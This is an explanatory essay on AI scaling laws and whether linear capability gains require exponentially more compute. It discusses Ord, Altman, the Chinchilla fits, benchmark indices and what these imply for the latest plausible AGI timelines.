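# Does AI need exponentially more compute for linear gains? The scaling-law evidence and the worst case for AGI timelines

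## What the claim says and how the choice of measure affects it

AI systems have improved for several reasons, and the most expensive is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build and run a model. On many published charts, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, such as ten. If that pattern holds for the abilities that matter, and nobody can keep multiplying compute, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that handles complex problems at human level in many fields, could arrive much later than current trends suggest.

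Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, writes in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that training a leading model took about 10^14 FLOP in 2010 and over 10^26 in 2025. That is an increase of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Developers use compute both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training, the first part of training, does this by having the model repeatedly predict the next word of a text. Running the finished model is called inference. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and more inference to giving that employee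 longer to do each job. The developer pays for pre-training once and for inference every time the model is used.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past models, that predicts performance from compute, the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Despite the name, it describes a pattern in measurements that may not continue.

### Ord's version and Altman's

Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), on the site of the research organisation Forethought, starts from a chart that OpenAI released with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The chart shows accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for high-school students rising steadily with compute, both in training and in inference. But the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute. Ord says the straight line therefore means that higher accuracy "requires exponentially more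 compute". In computer science, a need for exponentially more resources usually marks a problem as intractable, or at least intractable for the method in use. In a companion essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he contrasts this chart with that of Moore's law, the long doubling trend in the number of transistors on a chip. The Moore's law chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so its straight line understates progress, while the line in OpenAI's chart overstates it.

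His other example is the GPT models. GPT-2 took about 4×10^21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3×10^23 and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, so each visible improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, that training compute was growing fourfold a year while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a fixed baseline year, and on those estimates it grew about twelvefold a year. Ord replies that the compute needed still rises exponentially, because dividing it by three at every point leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. This holds only if an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale,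 and many do not. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Such innovations can change the shape of the curve.

A month after Ord's essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described much the same curve, but as good news. The first of his *Three Observations* (2025) is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. The third is that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

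The two observations are consistent. Let intelligence be I = log10 C, where C is compute. If value doubles with each unit of intelligence, then V = 2^I, which is about C^0.3, so value grows as a power of compute. If value grows tenfold with each unit, it rises in proportion to compute. If value is literally super-exponential in intelligence, it eventually grows faster than any fixed power of compute. Altman's argument rests entirely on this value, but he offers no measurement of it. Ord concedes that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the usual measures of quality. He and Altman therefore largely agree on how intelligence scales with compute, but disagree on how much a given level of intelligence is worth.

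### Types of returns

Write P for performance and C for compute.

Returns follow a power law when performance P and compute C are related by P = k·C^a, where k and a are positive constants. Each doubling of performance then requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The compute needed grows as P^(1/a), which is polynomial in P, so power-law returns are also called "polynomial returns".

Returns are logarithmic when performance P depends on compute C as P = b + k·log10 C. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds k to P, so the compute needed grows exponentially with P, in proportion to 10^(P/k).

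Sub-polynomial returns are a wider class, in which P grows more slowly than any positive power of compute C, so P/C^a tends to zero for every a above zero. Logarithmic returns are the standard example, but some functions in the class grow even more slowly, such as the logarithm of a logarithm.

Under bounded returns, performance can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much compute is used. A typical form is P = M − A·C^(−a), where M is the ceiling and the gap between P and M shrinks as a power of compute, C. Bounded returns are strictly also sub-polynomial, but the ceiling makes them worth treating separately.

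The table takes a system with performance 1 and multiplies its compute by a factor r. The constants are illustrative.

| Returns | Performance | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | r^0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.05 | r^0.05 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log10 r | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Slower than logarithmic | 1 + log10(1 + log10 r) | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.85 |
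| Bounded, ceiling at 2 | 2 − r^(−0.3) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.98 |

The second row uses an exponent of 0.05, which Ord takes from OpenAI's early curves for prediction error after inverting the error so that higher is better. As he notes, the compute required in that case grows polynomially with accuracy, not exponentially. Yet over a millionfold increase in compute, this power law gains far less than the logarithm in the row below it. With these constants, it would overtake the logarithm only after compute had grown by a factor of about 10^30. The type of returns determines what happens in the very long run, but the constants may matter more over the range of compute that anyone can buy.

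The type does change how exponential growth in compute translates into progress over time. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) made an earlier version of Ord's claim and contrasted it with the usual model in economics, where output is a product of inputs each raised to a power. Under a power law, if compute grows by a constant percentage each year, performance also grows by a constant, but smaller, percentage. Under logarithmic returns, the same growth in compute adds a constant amount to performance each year, so progress stays steady only as long as compute keeps growing exponentially.

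### The same games in Elo and in odds

All of this assumes a particular scale for P, which for most measures of AI performance somebody chose for convenience. Any rescaling that keeps models in the same order ranks them equally well. If P rises as the logarithm of compute, then 10^P rises as a power of compute, and taking logarithms reverses the change. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often pick a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of a gap between two scores to mean anything.

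Board games show this most clearly. Players of chess and many other games have Elo ratings, which are designed so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their odds of winning. Leaving draws aside, a player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained agents to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on small boards. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game only by playing against itself. The best Elo rating reached rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the slope stayed constant across board sizes. Measured in Elo points, then, linear gains took exponentially more compute.

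The same result can be expressed as odds. If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, an agent with r times its opponent's compute leads by c·log10 r points. Its odds of winning are then 10^(c·log10 r/400), or r^(c/400), which is a power law with exponent c/400. Neumann and Gros (2022) set out this equivalence in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data. The slope in Hex is therefore about 520 Elo points per tenfold increase, and ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 20. Jones's rule of thumb is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Those odds of two to one correspond to an exponent of 1, a little below the fitted value. In their own experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for both games,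 and they could not explain why the one for Hex was so much higher.

Both descriptions are of the same agents, so no further experiment could show that the returns in Hex are "really" logarithmic or "really" a power law.

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs from 1957 to 2019 gained 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and Go programs gained 246. They presented this as a departure from the economists' power law, but for these two games the departure comes from the Elo scale. Measured by the odds of winning, both results are power laws with an exponent of about 0.6. Fogelson and colleagues, including Thompson, now interpret the figures this way. They add that a third measure of the same strength, the share of games won against a fixed opponent, cannot exceed 100%.

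Rescaling the measure cannot remove every limit. The Connect Four agents' Elo ratings followed their straight line until they came within about ten points of a program that plays perfectly, and then levelled off.

### Units that matter

The claim therefore has content only when someone has a reason to care about the units of the measure. Two other cases studied by Thompson and colleagues come closer to this than the games do. US government forecasts of temperature three days ahead improved by a third of a degree Fahrenheit for each tenfold increase in computing power. At the oil company BP, the success rate of exploratory offshore wells, adjusted for the easier sites running out, rose by 43 percentage points per tenfold increase. An oil company cares how many of its wells are dry, and putting the success rate on a logarithmic scale does not change that number, so here the claim describes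 the world and not just the choice of measure. The evidence is thin, though. BP was the only one of four companies whose data Thompson and colleagues could use, and gains of 43 points per tenfold increase cannot continue for long because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The natural units for AGI are human working time, money and research output, though none of them is simple. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), which Toby Tremlett hosted with Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West considered a conversion that assumes people earn a constant hourly wage, so that a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much. He thought this implausibly simple. He also brought up a pair of OpenAI charts on which compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. At face value, they imply that revenue rises in proportion to compute, which is a power law with an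 exponent of 1, not a logarithmic relationship. Ord accepted the numbers but answered that the growing revenue more probably determines how much compute the company can afford. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. He seems right that two curves rising together can't show which one drives the other, so the exponent for money remains unknown.

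Research output may come in jumps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that logarithmic returns to inference would hold back the wide use of AI, but raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. Paying a thousand times more for a few extra points on a test would then be a bargain. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

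### What "worst case" means

The worst case for AGI timelines here means the latest arrival date that the evidence still allows. It is not a forecast. Some writers on AI safety use the phrase for the opposite, a very early arrival that leaves no time to prepare, so its meaning depends on the source.

How late that date falls depends first on the shape of returns, measured in units that matter. Suppose two curves both rise from 1 to 2 when compute grows tenfold. With each further tenfold increase, the first, a power law, doubles again, while the second, a logarithmic curve, adds 1. Measurements at the two ends of the first step could not distinguish them. But to reach 16, the power law needs 10^4 times the original compute and the logarithmic curve needs 10^15 times, which is a larger increase than the entire rise in training compute since 2010.

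It is also uncertain how long compute can keep multiplying. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, but that continued scaling after that "would require an economic transformation". In the discussion thread, Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027 on. He said a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones run out, as has happened before, but he was unwilling to count on it.

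The third unknown is whether AI speeds up its own research. If it does, effective compute could keep growing after the supply of chips has stopped keeping pace, and AGI could arrive much earlier than a late forecast implies. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. The scale-dependent algorithms that Davidson describes also weaken the feedback, because an improvement that works only in larger training runs does little for a developer whose hardware has stopped growing. Davidson guesses that this effect is small.

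## Prediction error in pretraining

Pretraining gives the cleanest measurements of returns to compute, because the task stays the same however large the model is. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 3 nats per token, the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, and at 1.7 nats, about 18%.

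### The OpenAI and Chinchilla formulas

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also varied the depth and width of the models, which made little difference. They then fitted a power law for each resource, for cases where the other resources were plentiful:

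- Parameters: L(N) = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076
- Data: L(D) = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute: L(C) = (3.1×10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64×10^19 FLOP each). The third formula assumes the best split of compute between a larger model and more data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula adds a constant:

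L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Their sum is the reducible loss.

The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, OpenAI's fit implied making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data, while DeepMind's fit implied increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On nearly every test, it beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had used the same compute but four times as many parameters and far less data. The formula is now also called Chinchilla.

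Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so the Chinchilla formula also implies a law for compute alone. As compute grows, the penalties for limited parameters and limited data shrink at the same rate if compute is split optimally between the two. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the law as L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), where E is the irreducible loss, K is a constant and κ = αβ/(α+β). The exponents for parameters and data are α and β. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, κ is 0.154.

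### What it costs to halve the loss

Ord's essay for Forethought starts from the OpenAI exponent, which makes loss proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Halving the loss then takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The OpenAI chart matches this, with loss falling from about 6 to 3 nats as compute rises from 10^(−7) to 10^(−1) petaflop/s-days. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Ord remarks that powers above 3 are rare in computer science.

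In his 80,000 Hours interview, he made this a general rule that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times the compute. The rule can't hold for long, because a second halving would take the loss from 3 nats to 1.5, below Kaplan and colleagues' rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They fitted no irreducible loss and saw no sign of their models approaching one, but they knew that the curve had to level off somewhere. Their own formulas conflict at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats, beyond which the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so they suggested 1.7 nats as the estimate.

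The law behind the million-fold figure should break down at about 9×10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, which is beyond even the top of that range.

Halving the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the irreducible loss, takes much less compute than halving the total loss. With κ = 0.154, it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute, compared with a million times for the total loss in the OpenAI chart. Subtracting the irreducible loss explains only part of this difference. If the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, the chart's fall from 6 to 3 nats is a fall in reducible loss from 4.3 to 1.3 nats. Over a millionfold increase in compute, that implies an exponent of about 0.087, so each halving takes roughly 3,000 times as much compute. The rest of the difference must come from the models, the data and how the two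 teams did their training and fitting.

The Chinchilla constants themselves needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of each point in a published chart. They found two faults in the original fit. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The refitted formula is:

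L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70. The compute exponent rises to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If both exponents move together by one standard error, that multiple ranges from about 40 to 62.

More recent experiments point the other way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 on models with up to 29 million parameters. They note that a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues, which used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), found values from 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, each halving requires about 1,700 times as much compute.

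| Fit | Irreducible loss (nats) | Compute exponent | Compute needed per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none fitted | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times (total loss) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.9 | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The teams used different text and tokenizers, so the values for irreducible loss are not strictly comparable. The differences in the exponents are a bigger problem for forecasts. Among the last three rows, the exponents differ by only a factor of two, but that changes the compute needed for a halving by a factor of 35. All of these experiments are also small by current standards. Chinchilla itself took about 6×10^23 FLOP, and the largest training runs now take more than 150 times as much.

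### The bend in the Chinchilla curve

Ord makes a stronger claim about Chinchilla. A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, but the line of lowest loss in the DeepMind chart is visibly curved. In his Forethought essay, Ord concludes that the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial, "meaning even worse scaling". If he is right, the curve would be direct evidence of sub-polynomial returns.

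Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the curve bends, and that straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of the points gave different predictions. But a constant added to a power law produces the same kind of bend. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of L = E + K·C^(−κ) is κ(L − E)/L, which shrinks as the loss L approaches the constant E. With the Chinchilla constants, the steepness falls from 0.067 at a loss of 3 nats to 0.036 at 2.2, so the curve becomes about half as steep even though the exponent κ has not changed.

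The constant also seems to be enough to explain the data. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula's errors cluster tightly around zero. It fails badly on only five runs, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and so were far from the best use of their compute. The researchers could read each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, so they could have missed a very slight extra bend.

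The formula implies that the best model size is an exact power law in compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw it grow more slowly than that at high budgets. This departure is unrelated to irreducible loss, and it matters more for choosing a model's size than for the loss the model reaches. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

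Whether Ord's remark is true therefore depends on the measure. If accuracy is one divided by total loss, it can never exceed 1/1.69, or 0.59, and the compute needed grows without bound as accuracy approaches that limit. These are the bounded returns of the previous section, which count as sub-polynomial. But the limit is a property of text, so even a perfect learner would face it. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment in which random tokens are added to every passage, raising every model's loss by a constant that no amount of learning can remove. The sensible measure is then the loss above that constant, or the reducible loss. Chinchilla's compute requirement grows as the 6.5th power of one divided by the reducible loss, which is steep but polynomial.

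The bend therefore doesn't support the idea that models learn more slowly than a power law predicts. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because a formula that fits over a limited range may fail beyond it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the power law as a local empirical model whose slope varies between experimental settings. *Skaling* (2026) illustrates the risk by comparing Chinchilla's formula with a new one that links the parameter and data terms. Both formulas explain over 99% of the variation in loss when fitted to a full set of training runs. When they were fitted only to an L-shaped subset of the runs, Chinchilla's error on the most distant extrapolation was about six times as large as the new formula's.

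Measured in nats, the returns to compute are worse than logarithmic. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a compute-only version of the Chinchilla scaling law, L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155), with C in FLOP. It gives a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats at GPT-3's compute, 0.13 at GPT-4's and 0.10 at 10^26 FLOP. These are predictions for models that divide compute optimally between parameters and data, not measurements of the GPT models. If they are roughly right, any amount of compute beyond 10^26 FLOP could lower the loss by only another tenth of a nat. The formula doesn't measure how useful that reduction would be.

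### Why the exponents are small

Theory allows larger exponents than the 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. They noted that the parameter penalty should shrink as N^(−1/2) for simple two-layer networks, and that the data penalty can shrink no faster than D^(−1/2) for the standard family of training methods. If both exponents were one half, κ would be 0.25, and each halving of the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute.

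One explanation for the small exponents is the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent features that matter for a prediction. A model that stores answers at scattered points and guesses in between needs twice as many points to halve the gaps on a line, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If its error is proportional to the gap, the error falls only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of points. Kaplan and colleagues mention that related models suggest an exponent is, very roughly, one divided by the number of relevant features. Their parameter exponent of 0.076 would imply about 13 features, but Chinchilla's 0.34 would imply about three, which is hard to believe for human language. The argument may explain why exponents are small, but it can't predict their size.

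Another explanation is that models learn common skills first and rarer ones later. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson appeal to this idea, citing work by Michaud and colleagues. A calculation shows how it produces a power law. Suppose text requires the nth most common skill with a frequency proportional to n^(−1.34), and each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is required. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a remaining loss roughly proportional to n^(−0.34). Doubling the number of skills removes only about a fifth of the remaining loss, because the new skills are required so rarely.

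Neither explanation is established. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear. This limits how far the laws can be trusted beyond the measured range, because no theory predicts where they should stop holding.

### Do better algorithms change the exponent?

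Ord holds that better algorithms leave the shape of the curve unchanged, which means that K falls in the compute law while κ stays fixed. Over a long enough range, a change in κ matters far more. If a lower K cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, it does so by the same factor however low a loss the developer wants. Raising κ from 0.154 to 0.178 would cut the compute multiplier for each halving of the loss from about 90 to 49, which over five halvings reduces the total compute needed by a factor of more than 20.

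The historical record seems to support Ord's view. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several statistical models to the results of past systems. In one that also allowed the exponents to change over time, other efficiency gains still accounted for most of the progress. A model in which only the exponents could change did about as badly as one that assumed no algorithmic progress.

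That earlier work estimated that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find where the gain had come from. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most of these had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76.

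When both designs were trained at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The two designs appear to have different exponents, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the advantage is a factor of 352. Moving from OpenAI's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. This factor also grows with compute, although not through a simple change of exponent. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is a factor of 3,360, and the original estimate was 6.5 times as large. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360 on a logarithmic scale.

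This contradicts Ord's claim as a general rule, because the largest single improvement seems to have changed the exponent. His claim does fit most of the later improvements. A Transformer without them had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so they lowered only the constant. The factor of 352 is much less certain than the factor of 29, because it is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from models of at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. They did not test anything introduced after 2023.

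Scale dependence also makes the usual growth rates for effective compute ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network to process each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. The algorithm is the same in both comparisons, and the apparent progress comes from training it with more compute.

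A shortage of chips could therefore slow AI progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the second effect may be substantial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their finding conclusive, which seems too strong for a result that relies on so much extrapolation. The paper illustrates the danger with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. Once the quality of the algorithms reaches T, improving them further doesn't increase capability until compute grows.

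But the same paper offers another explanation. Developers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find improvements that work at a fixed scale. It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right, because compute was growing throughout.

### What loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token, so it can hide differences in what two models can do. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It also scored higher overall on an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, but it scored a few points lower in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to an economy's total output, which can grow smoothly without showing which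 technologies are behind the growth.

Small differences in loss can also add up. Over 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss 0.1 nats lower typically gives the actual text a probability e^100 times higher. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss. They take the growth of this number as the difference shrinks as a sign that cheap models will converge with expensive ones. The formula can also support the opposite reading, because at a difference of 0.01 nats it gives only 265 tokens. The observer could then detect a gap that looks negligible on a loss chart from less than a page of text. One attempt to put an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI uses similar reasoning.

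Loss on human text is also a limited measure of a model's abilities. A model that reached the irreducible loss would predict such text as well as possible, but some valuable abilities may hardly appear in it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their conclusions hold for models that learn from synthetic data or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These methods change what a model learns, so it could become much better at a task while its loss on ordinary text barely changed.

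## Benchmark scores and capability indices

People who use AI judge a model by what it can do, not by its loss. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which each model gets a score between 0 and 100%. These scores tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, staying near the bottom at first, then climbing steeply and flattening near the top. A chart that covers only the flat part at the top can make it look as if compute has stopped helping.

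### From token errors to an S-curve

Fogelson and colleagues derive the S-curve from the power law for loss. Let L be the reducible loss, which falls with compute C as L = K·C^(−κ). If the irreducible loss is small enough to ignore, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). Suppose an answer takes T tokens, the model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent. Then:

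accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−K·T·C^(−κ))

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this relationship is a lopsided S-shape called a Gompertz curve. It is steepest at 37% accuracy and levels off at the top more gradually than it rises from the bottom.

At high accuracy, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate ε is roughly LT. The error rate therefore falls as the same power of compute as the loss, so on the original Chinchilla fit, halving it also takes about 90 times as much compute. Taking logarithms gives:

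log10(1/ε) ≈ κ·log10 C − log10(K·T)

The left-hand side is the number of nines of reliability, which is 1 at 90% accuracy, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. Nines therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and on the same fit each extra nine takes about 3 million times as much compute.

The table applies the formula to a model that starts with an accuracy of 0.7%.

| Compute | Accuracy | Gain over previous row | Nines |
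|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | – | 0.00 |
| 10^2 | 8.5% | 7.9 points | 0.04 |
| 10^4 | 29.8% | 21.3 points | 0.15 |
| 10^6 | 55.1% | 25.3 points | 0.35 |
| 10^8 | 74.6% | 19.5 points | 0.60 |
| 10^10 | 86.6% | 12.0 points | 0.87 |
| 10^12 | 93.2% | 6.6 points | 1.16 |

In the lower half of the table, the gains in percentage points shrink while the gains in nines approach a steady 0.31 per row. The model learns in the same way throughout, so the difference comes from the measure. Returns are bounded when measured as accuracy, logarithmic when measured in nines, and follow a power law when measured as 1/ε, the average number of tasks the model attempts for each one it fails.

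The derivation is idealised. Real models can notice and correct a wrong step, and most answers can be worded in more than one way. Real tests also have different floors and ceilings. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

The need to get every token right may also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of multiplication. A model writes the answer one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Its score can therefore rise sharply even when its accuracy on each digit improves only a little.

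### How Epoch's index works

A single benchmark can separate models only while they are on the steep part of its curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks to cover a longer range. Their method gives each model a capability M and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute.

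The formula fits equally well if we shift every capability and difficulty by the same amount, or stretch the whole scale and reduce the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and now uses 41 benchmarks.

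Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute and found a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute:

M = k·ln C + b

The constant b represents algorithm quality. To estimate k separately from improvements in algorithms, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models built from the same recipe. The estimates of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. With that average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 points on Epoch's index. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by increasing compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much.

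Three families of four models are thin evidence. A line fitted to all the models with known compute has a steeper slope of 0.22, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so that slope overstates the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that the true relationship may not be a straight line.

The best models have improved quickly on this scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15 points a year from April 2024. More compute accounts for only part of this. Ho and colleagues, using their own units, found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. They estimated that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year even with compute held fixed, with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5.

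### What a point means

Epoch AI calls the absolute values of its capability index "meaningless by themselves". The scale is linear in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Steady gains in points therefore meant exponential growth in task length.

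The straight line against log compute is also partly to be expected. Near the top of a benchmark, the scoring formula makes ln(1/ε) approximately s(M − D), where ε is again the error rate, so capability M rises roughly linearly with the number of nines of reliability. The derivation from token errors already predicts that the number of nines rises with the logarithm of compute.

Like Elo ratings, this result can be expressed as odds. On WinoGrande, the formula gives odds of e^M to 1 for a right answer. If M = 0.168·ln C + b, those odds grow as C^0.168, a power law, so doubling them takes about 60 times as much compute. This is between the 49 and 90 times that the two Chinchilla fits give for halving the reducible loss, but the match may be a coincidence because M's unit comes from one arbitrarily chosen test.

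Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which a score rises linearly with capability between 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped formula. The two formulas give different answers about which gains are equal in size, and the data don't show which formula is correct.

Linear gains on the index therefore take exponentially more compute, but the index has no natural unit, so this does not establish how AI's usefulness grows with compute. The index is better suited to ranking models and comparing the pace of progress in different periods, though even comparing pace assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

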